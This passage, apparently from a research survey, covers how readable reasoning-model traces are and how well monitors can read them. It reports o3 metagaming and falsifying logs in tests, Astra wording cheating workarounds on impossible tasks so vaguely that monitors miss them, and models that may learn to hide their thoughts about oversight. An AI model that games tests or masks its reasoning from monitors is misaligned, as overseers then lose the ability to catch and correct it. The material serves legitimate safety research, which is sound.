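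This is mostly semantic drift, though the grammar suffers too. In another test, the same version of o3 wrote "Myself want to pass". Such language is much less extreme than the private codes that agents invented from scratch, because most of the words keep their usual meaning and help the reader guess the rest. The guess may still be wrong, since "vantage of conversation" could mean the other party's view of the conversation rather than a record of it, and that difference matters if the question is what the overseers can see.

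The meaning of a word can also shift during training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through successive versions of o3. The researchers used five tests in which the model plays a part in a story, such as an agent that has recorded values above a permitted limit and might falsify the log. They checked whether each use of a word referred to something inside the story or to whoever might be scoring or supervising the model from outside. O3 rarely used the words early in training, but later it used them more often, and more of those uses referred to the outside scorer or supervisor.

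If the story is about a basketball team, "the scoreboard" would mean the one on the gym wall early in training. Later, "the scoreboard may check this" might mean that a hidden grading program may check the model's work. A monitor that searches for "grader" or "evaluation" would miss the sentence, and so would a person skimming it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual reading to find terms of this kind. Words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" were easier to notice because they sometimes appear in passages that have visibly broken down.

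"Redwood", from the name of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has gone through a similar change. In the five tests, o3 used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", for a range of things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed GPT-5 attributing METR's tests to Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may not have been mistaken about the source, since it seems to use the name for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing.

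Word counts have their own limits. A ratio of 60,000 is possible only because the word is so rare on the web, and a trace that gets stuck repeating a phrase adds dozens of uses without becoming harder to follow. Counts also miss words that nobody has noticed, and they would barely change if a common word such as "check" took on a new meaning. *Metagaming matters* avoids this last problem by comparing meanings, but only for words the researchers had already picked out, and only in five artificial tests of one model.

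Researchers disagree about whether outcome reward alone produced o3's vocabulary or whether something particular to OpenAI's training did.

### Words from other alphabets

Foreign characters are easier to count, because a program can find them without knowing what they mean. OpenAI published such a count in February 2026 in the system card (the report on tests and safeguards that a developer releases with a new model) for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Apollo Research examined a nearly finished version and found that 0.55% of the tokens in its reasoning were in a non-Latin script. The share was 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2.

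That is about 34 times GPT-5's rate, which was very low. A trace of 5,000 tokens would contain about 28 non-Latin tokens, compared with at most one for GPT-5. These tokens often made sense in context, as in the invented example "now we need to проверить the output", where the Russian word means "check". Translation recovers the meaning, as it does for R1-Zero's switches between English and Chinese. Apollo also found that such words were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, where translating them would help a reader less.

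The measure provides little information about the rest of the trace. It doesn't count words like "vantage" and "watchers", or a switch to Spanish or Vietnamese, which use the Latin alphabet. GPT-5's share is almost zero, even though METR found it using "Redwood" in its odd sense. The rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex does show that a company's newer model can be less tidy than its predecessors in this one respect.

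### Shorter traces and milder wording

Published results on OpenAI's later models mostly concern monitorability rather than legibility. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, a review of that model's system card, describes its monitorability as mostly similar to that of past models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

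In the tests behind that statement, Astra carries out a task, and a second model acts as a monitor and answers a question about what Astra did. For example, the monitor may have to decide whether a hint influenced the answer, or whether Astra cheated on a programming task. The monitor sees only the trace, only the actions and final output, or everything. OpenAI scores it with a measure called g-mean²:

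$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of true cases that the monitor detects, and TNR is the share of false cases that it correctly rules out. A monitor that detects 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0.

When the monitor was given only the trace, it scored lower for Astra than for Sol at most trace lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, rather than because its words were less readable. Its traces were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. In several of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

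The wording itself mattered in one group of tests. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra's short traces remained harder to monitor than Sol's of the same length. This was mostly because of the monitor's threshold for separating suspicious from innocent work. But Astra also tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code modularization (dividing a program into separate parts), while Sol more openly described it as getting around the constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible", but doesn't think it necessarily shows deliberate concealment.

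Counting strange words or foreign characters would not detect this change. "I'll move this into its own module" is good English and may well be true, but it resembles pragmatic drift because it misleads a reader about what is going on.

The monitor in these tests was GPT-5.6 Sol itself. A model from the same company may understand phrases that would puzzle a person, because it was trained in a similar way. A good score from such a monitor is therefore weaker evidence that people can read the traces than a poor score is that they can't.

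### Traces that outsiders can't read

Independent researchers have mostly measured legibility in open models, which anyone can download and run. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because the companies' interfaces provide only summaries of the traces.

A summary can't replace the trace in a study of legibility. If a trace contains "the watchers may inspect vantage", a competent summarizer could turn it into "the model considers whether evaluators will read the conversation". The summary is easy to read because the summarizer has already interpreted the trace, and nobody outside the company can check that interpretation. Readers of a summary also can't tell whether the original was in English.

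Even professional evaluators don't always get the full text of a model's reasoning traces. Apollo Research could read Astra's traces for two of the three days it spent testing the model. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

This makes it difficult to compare companies. OpenAI has published more examples of strange reasoning than most, partly because it has let outsiders such as Apollo read its traces and report on them. A company that has published no such examples may have more readable traces, or may have shown fewer of them. Jose's comparison helps somewhat because the same judge graded Claude and the open models, and Claude scored better. But the hosting fault made R1 look worse than it was, which exaggerated at least the gap between Claude and R1.

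### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

Roytburg and colleagues measure legibility by giving part of a strong model's trace to a much weaker model and checking whether it can finish the problem, rather than by asking a judge for an opinion. The weaker model should be able to continue from steps that are written out, but it will get stuck if the strong model has skipped steps that it can do internally.

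The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on 7,033 problems from mathematics competitions, graduate-level science and the logic puzzles in American law school admissions tests. The weak models were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. Neither had been trained specifically to write out its reasoning. Each received the beginning of a trace, ranging from the first 2% of the steps to the whole trace, and had 1,024 tokens to continue it and give an answer. The researchers used only problems that the strong models had solved, so the weak models never had to recover from a wrong trace.

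The main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the weak model's average accuracy over all the places where the trace can stop:

$$\text{FOTU} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of 50 stopping points (2%, 4% and so on up to 100%), and $\mu(x)$ is the share of problems the weak model solves after reading the first $x$ percent of each trace. Suppose there were only one problem and ten evenly spaced stopping points. If the weak model solves the problem once it has read at least 40% of the trace, it succeeds at seven of the ten points and the trace scores 70%. If it needs at least 90%, the trace scores 20%.

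A trace could cheat by opening with "the answer is 5". The weak model would copy the answer and succeed at every stopping point, although the trace contains no reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues therefore use a second measure, which looks at how the points of first success are spread out:

$$\text{SOTU} = -\frac{1}{\log |X|}\sum_{x \in X} h(x)\log h(x)$$

In this formula, $h(x)$ is the share of traces for which the weak model first succeeds at point $x$, excluding traces where it never succeeds. If all of a model's traces revealed the answer in the first 2%, SOTU would be 0. If first successes were spread evenly over the 50 points, it would be 1. If half were at one point and half at another, it would be about 0.18.

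The table shows how the models ranked. A rank of 1 is best, and for length it means the shortest traces.

| Model | Accuracy on the problems | FOTU rank | SOTU rank | Length rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 11 | 7 |
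| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems, but its reasoning traces came second to last in helping a weaker model solve them. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models write some of the least transferable traces. That is too strong as a general rule, because Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy and their traces came first and third in helping the weaker model. Across all the models, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer (how much the traces helped) was −0.39, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings and 0 no relationship.

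Length matters more, with a correlation of 0.68 between longer traces and better transfer. Gemma-3-12B used 686 tokens on average and OpenReasoning-32B used 5,716, which gave the second model far more room to explain its steps. A ranking adjusted for length still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original. The researchers also dropped every stopping point after the correct answer first appeared in the trace. The resulting rankings agreed with the original ones at 0.84 on average, so the weak models were doing more than copying the answer. The choice of weak model also made little difference.

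Jose's judge rated R1 and QwQ among the least legible models, yet they came third and fourth on this measure. The hosting fault may explain part of the difference for R1, but the two methods would give different results even without it because they measure different things. A judge gives a high score to a short, polished trace that jumps from the question to the answer, while a weak model gets little help from it. A rambling trace that repeats every step may get a low score from the judge and still help the weak model reach the solution. A monitor that has to check the reasoning also needs the steps, so in that respect transfer is closer to what an overseer cares about.

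To test the connection, Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to judge whether a trace was correct. Some of the wrong traces contained natural errors, from problems that most of the 12 models had failed. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and changed the rest to match. On mathematics, a larger share of the traces that the weak monitor flagged were actually wrong when the model had a higher transfer score. With Phi-3-Mini as the monitor, the correlation between this share and the transfer score was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones.

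The monitor was much worse at detecting GPT-OSS-120B's own mistakes than errors inserted into its reasoning. The researchers combined false alarms and missed errors into a score called F1, where 1 is perfect. For GPT-OSS-120B, the monitor scored 0.83 on inserted errors but only 0.47 on the model's own mistakes. For DeepSeek-R1, the scores were 0.90 and 0.85. The monitor scored 0.63 on the mistakes of GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller and less accurate version of OpenAI's model, so these were easier to catch than the larger model's mistakes.

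On the law school puzzles, models with better transfer again caused fewer false alarms, but the monitor did not catch more of their errors. On the science questions, no benefit remained after the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that a weak monitor can recheck a line of algebra but not a fact about chemistry that it never learned. Li and colleagues' jury accepted a false claim about a buffer overflow for much the same reason.

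The correlations rest on about a dozen models, so one or two unusual ones could change them a good deal. The test also used a weak language model in place of human readers, and it is an imperfect substitute. It may be helped by a stock phrase that means nothing to a person, or fail at a step that any mathematics student could fill in. A model with o3's vocabulary might score well or badly, depending on whether the weak model could guess what "vantage" meant.

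Roytburg and colleagues also examined three reward models, networks that developers use to score text during training. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the reward models' scores had almost no correlation with transfer. A developer who trained a model on those scores would have no reason to expect its traces to become easier for a weaker reader to follow.

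## Is drift the default, or an accident of how some models were trained?

OpenAI's o3 gives familiar words new meanings in its traces, while Claude and many open models write something close to ordinary English. In 2026, several researchers argued online about which is the normal result of outcome reward. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who co-wrote the studies of o3's vocabulary, thinks outcome reward causes semantic drift unless something in training prevents it. The bloggers 1a3orn and nostalgebraist think a trace's style depends mostly on the text a model imitated before reinforcement learning and on training details that differ between companies.

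The two sides agree more than the tone of their debate suggests. Neither expects a model to invent a complete new language. Schoen thinks easy fixes for drift probably exist, and nostalgebraist doesn't claim that models always end up writing tidy English. They disagree about what would happen if a model started with readable traces and then trained on outcome reward for a long time, with nothing done to keep the traces readable. Schoen's view implies that a readable trace is a sign that the developer has intervened, perhaps without saying so, while the bloggers' view implies that a developer who starts with readable traces may not need to do much more.

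### Shorthand copied from people

1a3orn gave DeepSeek's V3.2 model puzzles about the order of events named after animals. Its traces became terser as they went on, with fewer words such as "is" and "are" and lists that lost the spaces after their commas. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a penalty for length, so the terseness could be the start of a compressed private language.

But a compressed language should use fewer tokens, and some of the model's abbreviations use more. It shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 after 1a3orn wrote the words out. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the way people write hurried notes. In another trace, a model wrote the Chinese phrase for "also don't know" with a wrong last character, 到 instead of 道. The two characters sound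 the same, so a person typing on a phonetic keyboard could easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so the mistake probably came from human text.

The token counts are good evidence about the abbreviations, but they don't cover the missing verbs, and leaving out "is" does save a token. Text with a human origin can also be hard to read. Schoen compares some of o3's traces to notes typed quickly on a phone, which would make little sense to anyone but the writer. DeepSeek also rewarded V3.2 for keeping to one language, so V3.2 isn't evidence of what happens when nothing protects the wording.

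1a3orn argues more broadly that odd text is inefficient. Companies pay for every token, and good training should favor whatever works best, so models should be pushed back toward English. People solving hard problems invent notation, as they did for calculus, but they don't invent whole languages. Other participants replied that people's language stays stable because they also have to understand each other, whereas only the model itself reads its trace.

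The argument applies to odd text that wastes tokens, but not to changes that use no extra tokens. In the game with four objects, a code with "cup" and "hat" swapped was exactly as efficient as English. 1a3orn accepts that this kind of drift is a separate possibility that the token counts don't address, but considers it unlikely because of how models are pretrained.

### How unusual is o3?

Nostalgebraist considers o3 the exception. Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models all write traces much closer to ordinary English, and some of them are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. Nostalgebraist argues that if o3's style were the normal result, some other company that followed a simple training recipe and didn't care much about readability should have arrived at it too.

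Schoen replies that outsiders don't know what those companies did to their models' traces, so the readable ones aren't evidence for either side. Nostalgebraist objects that this makes the theory that drift is the default impossible to test, because an unreadable trace counts in its favor and a readable one is attributed to hidden countermeasures. Schoen similarly objects that blaming each odd model on a fault in its own training can explain anything afterwards, but couldn't have predicted the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex. Both objections are fair, and comparing finished models won't settle the matter as long as companies keep their training secret.

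R1-Zero is more informative because DeepSeek published its training recipe. The model had no example traces to imitate and only a weak KL penalty, and its traces mixed languages and became hard to read. This supports Schoen's view. But nostalgebraist remembers the traces as much more readable than o3's, which suggests that reward alone causes milder drift than o3 shows, at least in a training run of that size.

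Jose's paper on illegible traces seemed to add more cases until the hosting fault undermined its results for R1. In the discussion under *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose said that Schoen's claims still hold up well without the paper. 1a3orn, who had read hundreds of traces from open models without finding the same kind of gibberish, counts only two independent sources of evidence for truly strange traces: Jose's paper, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 models, which 1a3orn treats as a single case because they are so closely related. 1a3orn also suspected that OpenAI's published examples were extremely selective, but conceded, after another participant pointed to the word counts, that the odd words are very common.

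### One model before and after

Versions of o3 saved at different points in training are better evidence about cause, because they show how a single model changed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that words such as "watchers" took on new uses during training meant to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. The text o3 imitated earlier may have supplied the words, but it can't fully explain a change that came afterwards.

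Some of the change in o3's language may come from a change in what it wrote about. Over the same period, o3 wrote more about how someone might be scoring or monitoring it, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming. In alignment tests, the share of traces in which it said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. Writing more about graders requires words for them, and "watchers" is a fairly natural choice. 1a3orn argues that the changes fall far short of a new language. Schoen replies that the claim was never about a new language, and that several terms changed more than 1a3orn allows.

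Longer traces don't explain the increase in metagaming. In a test where the model might falsify a log, metagaming became more common while the traces stayed about the same length. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also saw metagaming increase in more recent training runs, so the increase isn't unique to o3. They don't report whether words also took on new meanings in those runs.

The repeated filler in o3's traces, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", seems to have a different origin. As part of its safety training, OpenAI had o3 imitate example traces. Schoen later arranged the release of a few traces from before this stage, and says that, to his surprise, such filler is far rarer in them than in the finished model. He now attributes most of the filler to the safety training. The published post doesn't make this claim, and outsiders have too few of the earlier traces to check it. Nostalgebraist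 accepts that outcome reward probably didn't cause the repetition, but still finds the earlier traces harder to read than those of any other model, including R1-Zero.

If Schoen is right about the filler, o3's most notorious passages are weak evidence of what outcome reward does to reasoning traces. They would also show that training directly on traces can make traces less readable, which would weaken the idea that such training must be what made other model families readable.

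Safety training can also remove evidence from a trace for reasons that are unclear. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says o3 may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or may have learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

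### Gibberish in Meta's training run

When asked for evidence from outside OpenAI, Schoen cited Meta's report on *CWM*, which found that gibberish can be reinforced late in training when the attempts containing it succeed. Meta trained the model on software repairs, programming contests and mathematics, and used programs to check the results. A software repair could take up to 128 turns. It earned a reward of 1 if it passed a set of hidden tests, and otherwise 0 or −1 depending on how closely it resembled the real fix. Meta used no KL penalty, having found another way to keep the model's outputs varied.

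Meta stopped the increase in gibberish with a filter. It threw out any attempt containing a token that was both rare in the vocabulary and had a probability in context below about 1 in 950,000. That is less than the token's chance of being picked at random from the vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The filter worked better than rules based only on a token's probability and position.

This is reasonable evidence that outcome reward can reinforce nonsense in a model unrelated to o3. Nostalgebraist accepts that, but points out that it doesn't explain why some companies' models are more readable than others. Meta was also describing a training recipe, not reporting a controlled experiment. It doesn't say how common the gibberish was or show a matching run without the filter. In the final recipe, a third of the training data was examples for the model to imitate, so reward wasn't the only training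 signal.

The gibberish also differs from o3's vocabulary. Meta's filter rejects an attempt if it contains even one rare token to which the model assigned a very low probability. A sentence like "the watchers may check" would probably pass, because o3 uses words like "watchers" and "vantage" habitually. Meta's result is therefore stronger evidence that reward can damage a trace's language than that it changes what words mean.

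### What Anthropic has disclosed

Claude's traces matter to both sides because they are readable and because Anthropic has disclosed some of how it trains them. According to an answer to the forum question *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, Anthropic put some training pressure on the traces of models before the 4.5 series, then stopped, but trained later models to imitate data from the earlier ones. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card (Anthropic, 2025) clarifying that it had continued to refrain from training on the model's reasoning trace.

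Anthropic accidentally trained some later models on their traces. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's traces to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and counts it as at least the second independent incident. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed more exposure in newer models. The report covers events up to July 15, according to Zvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Webull, a brokerage that publishes news summaries, reports that the exposure affected at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic aims to bring it below 0.1% with new controls.

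| Claude models | Training on their traces |
|---|---|
| Before the 4.5 series | Some deliberate pressure |
| 4.5 series | No deliberate pressure, but imitation of data from earlier models |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Accidental exposure to the training signal |
| Mythos Preview | Accidental exposure in about 8% of episodes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Accidental exposure in at least 2.7% of episodes |

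Nostalgebraist sees the newer models as evidence that the starting point matters. If large amounts of reinforcement learning always made traces unreadable unless the developer penalized unreadability, Claude's traces should have become less readable after Anthropic stopped applying pressure, and nostalgebraist saw no sign of that. Imitating readable traces from earlier models may have kept Claude's readable. Schoen thinks that no Claude model has been free of pressure on its traces, because of the accidents, the inherited data, and spillover, where training a model's replies also changes how it reasons. Schoen also notes that Claude rarely writes clipped phrases such as "linter complaining", which a length penalty would normally encourage.

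Exposure in 8% of episodes might be enough to prevent drift if nothing pushes the other way. If the frozen English listener replaces the learning listener in 8% of rounds of the four-object game, plain English still earns 1 on average, while a code with two words swapped earns 0.96 and a code that keeps no English meanings earns 0.92. Training would then favor English, even though using it doesn't affect the reward in the other 92% of rounds.

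The comparison assumes that the exposed episodes rewarded plain language, which isn't known. Nostalgebraist points out that the graders had no instructions about what to do with the traces. They might have favored clear reasoning or reasoning that merely looked good, or they might have ignored the wording. Claude is therefore weak evidence for either side. Its reasoning may not always be readable, either. A commenter in the discussion *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output* mentions a section on "illegible reasoning" in the system card for Fable and Mythos.

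### How a habit passes from one model to the next

Developers often train a new model to imitate text from an older one before reinforcement learning begins. This saves time because the new model doesn't have to discover how to reason from scratch, but it also rewards copying the older model's habits. If the older model writes "vantage" in 30% of the places where a person would write "record", the new model will tend to do the same, and reinforcement learning will start with that habit already in place.

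OpenAI traced the cause of a habit of this kind in its models' replies, which increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The first clue was that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

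OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, but they happened to occur in the playful writing that the reward favored.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only to samples with them. Some of the model's outputs then became examples for later models to imitate. In the examples used for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

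OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to limit these mentions.

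The goblins appeared in replies, where the reward scored the style directly and users could complain. A similar habit in a hidden trace might take longer to notice. The case shows that a word can spread for no useful reason and outlast the reward that started it. It also fits nostalgebraist's view that OpenAI's models pick up verbal reflexes more readily than other models do, in their replies as well as their traces. But it doesn't show that a stray reward caused o3's vocabulary, and nobody has identified such a reward.

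The GPT-5 models may have inherited their odd wording from o3. METR's excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain "marinade" and "illusions", two words that o3 used often. 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If the guess is right, the odd wording in the later models comes from the same accident and isn't new evidence about the effects of reward.

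Another participant asked why OpenAI wouldn't filter out the odd traces first. One problem is that few traces may be clean. If an odd word appears about once in every 1,000 words, roughly 95% of 3,000-word traces will contain at least one, so a strict filter would discard nearly all of them. Rewriting the traces would keep more of them but might change the reasoning.

A model can also inherit readable habits from another company's model. Before reinforcement learning, Meta trained *CWM* on public collections of reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 and on traces from its own earlier versions. In early experiments, the model's traces were long from the start and it improved slowly, which Meta attributed to the imitated examples. Changing the markers around the reasoning made its responses shorter and more varied and improved its final performance. So the style came partly from the examples,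 as 1a3orn and nostalgebraist would expect, but it was tied to the markers, which Meta could change.

If several of the readable model families on nostalgebraist's list learned from the same few models' traces, they are not independent cases, just as GPT-5 may not be independent of o3.

### Does the odd text do anything?

The two sides also disagree about whether odd text helps a model reach the right answer or is just left over from training. Nostalgebraist gave o3 a string of words it often uses, including "marinade", "parted" and "illusions", and asked it to think about them until it worked out what they meant. O3 counted letters, looked for synonyms and tried ciphers. Then it got stuck in a loop and wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times, without noting any connection to the words it was trying to explain.

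Nostalgebraist takes this as a sign that the words carry little meaning for the model. Schoen doubts that a model's ability to explain a word shows whether it can use the word in its reasoning. People can also use grammar they can't explain. Schoen agrees that long repetitions are almost certainly useless, but disagrees that every odd term is. For example, deleting "watchers" from "watchers might check" removes the subject of the sentence.

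Jose suggests a possibility in between, that odd tokens may help indirectly by giving the model more steps in which to compute, even if the words themselves mean nothing. Jose would expect deleting them to reduce performance slightly. nostalgebraist thinks deleting them could hurt o3's performance simply because o3 has come to depend on them, even if a differently trained model would never have needed them.

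Deleting the odd text isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, so a better test would also replace it in two ways. The predictions below assume that the changes don't confuse the model merely because they are unfamiliar, which a real test would have to check.

| If the odd text is ... | Delete it | Replace it with neutral filler of equal length | Replace it with a correct plain-English version |
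|---|---|---|---|
| Left over from training | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Useful only as extra computing steps | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change if the length is similar |
| Shorthand for real content | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Little change, but a longer trace |

The answer may differ from word to word. Loops of "disclaim" look like leftovers from training, V3.2's missing verbs look like shorthand, and "watchers" has a meaning readers can learn. All three could arise even if the odd wording worked no better than plain English.

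### An experiment that would separate the two views

Future Claude models could partly test these two views. If Anthropic keeps reasoning traces away from the training signal, the meanings of words should gradually drift on Schoen's view, while on nostalgebraist's the traces can stay readable as long as the starting examples are readable. But if each generation imitates the last, the earlier training pressure could still keep the new models' traces readable, and slow drift would be hard to see.

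A controlled experiment would start with several copies of one pretrained model. Some would imitate traces that people had checked for readability, and others would imitate traces full of o3's vocabulary. All would then go through the same long training on outcome reward, with no KL penalty and no reward for language. In some runs, the grader would also see the traces in 8% of episodes. The arguments on each side imply roughly these results:

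| Traces imitated at the start | Grader sees traces | 1a3orn and nostalgebraist | Schoen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Never | Mostly stay readable | Word meanings drift |
| Readable | In 8% of episodes | Mostly stay readable | Less drift, or none |
| Odd | Never | Mostly stay odd | Stay odd and may drift further |

The first row matters most because it is the only one where the predictions clearly conflict. Researchers would need to repeat that experiment from several random starting points. If some runs drifted and others didn't, that would support nostalgebraist's view that the reward leaves the wording open and small details determine it. They should also vary any length penalty separately, so they don't mistake compression for drift.

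The researchers could test for changes in meaning by giving a later model's partial traces to a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning and seeing whether the copy can continue them. The copy might fail because it is weaker and the problem is hard, so it should also get a plain-English version of the same steps. If it can use the plain version but not the original, the language has probably drifted. People would need to take the same test, since two related models may share habits that a person doesn't.

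The runs would have to be long, because Meta saw gibberish increase only later in training, and in the translation game, supervised self-play kept the English intact for about 150,000 steps before it collapsed. Nobody in the debate cited an experiment like this. Nostalgebraist says there is little evidence about what makes traces more or less readable, and Schoen concedes that no one has run a carefully controlled study of the Anthropic case.

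## What keeps a reasoning model's trace readable, and at what cost?

Developers can try to keep traces readable without first knowing why they drift. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to follow, so for its successor, R1, the company trained the model on cleaned-up examples and added a reward for staying in one language. Other researchers have tested rewards for text that a weaker model can check and for traces that reveal what the model will do next. These methods reduce accuracy or require more computation or human work, and some could make a trace easier to read but less truthful.

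### Cleaning the examples

DeepSeek began R1's training by having the pretrained model imitate thousands of traces in a conversational style that people could follow. Some came from R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, DeepSeek filtered these traces carefully and human annotators corrected them. A model with messy traces can therefore still provide training data for a model with more readable ones.

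After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the improved model to write a much larger set of examples. It sampled several responses to each question and kept only the correct ones. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the output as "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", so the company also discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and then trained the original pretrained model on the whole set. Odd habits from the earlier reinforcement learning could therefore reach the new model only through examples that passed the filter.

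This filter checks the form of a trace, not what its words mean. It would remove a trace that switches to Chinese halfway through, but keep one that uses "vantage", as o3 does, to mean a record of a conversation. Catching the second trace would take a reader who notices that the word doesn't fit.

The cleaning required human work and extra sampling, but it is hard to tell whether it reduced accuracy. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the finished R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME competition, slightly above R1-Zero's 77.9%. But R1 also had more stages of training, which could have offset any loss from the cleaning.

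### A reward for words in one language

During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also gave R1 a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

A trace of 1,000 words with 100 Chinese words among the English earns a language reward of 0.9, which DeepSeek added directly to the other rewards. If a right answer earns 1, a right answer after a trace entirely in Chinese earns the same total as a wrong answer after a trace entirely in English. This puts considerable pressure on a model to stay in the target language, at least if it would otherwise switch completely.

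DeepSeek compared training with and without this reward. With it, mathematics scores stayed about level and programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer traces they can read.

DeepSeek's reward depends only on which language each word belongs to, so it can prevent a switch to Chinese but can't stop an English word from taking on a new meaning. "They can inspect vantage of conversation" would earn the full reward. Even the fluency reward in the translation game was stricter, since it penalized scrambled word order.

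It didn't eliminate switching, either. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, still found mixed languages in R1's traces, especially when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave both DeepSeek models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese. R1 switched languages on 27.1% of them and R1-Zero on only 10.9%, the reverse of what DeepSeek's account would suggest. Li, Xin and colleagues think this may be because they had the models always choose the most probable token, instead of sampling according to the probabilities, as models normally do.

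Their other figures suggest a further explanation. Only 0.38% of R1's tokens were in a language other than the question's, compared with 0.82% of R1-Zero's. R1 switched more often but for much shorter stretches. The language-consistency reward depends on the share of foreign words, not the number of switches, so a single English term in a Chinese trace barely lowers the reward.

### Keeping the trace in the user's language

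A Ukrainian speaker may want to read a trace in Ukrainian. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), researchers trained small models on school mathematics problems translated into five languages, rewarding correct answers. In the clearest case, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reasoned mostly in Ukrainian at first. Between about steps 100 and 250 of training, its traces switched almost entirely to English and its accuracy rose sharply.

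The model switched to English because of the policy gradient. It occasionally tried a problem in English, and these attempts succeeded more often because it had learned more of its mathematics from English text. Training made the successful attempts more likely, so the next batch contained more English.

The table shows results for some of the remedies the researchers tried, using the same Llama model tested in Ukrainian on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and harder ones (MATH500).

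| Training | Accuracy, school problems | Ukrainian words | Accuracy, harder problems | Ukrainian words |
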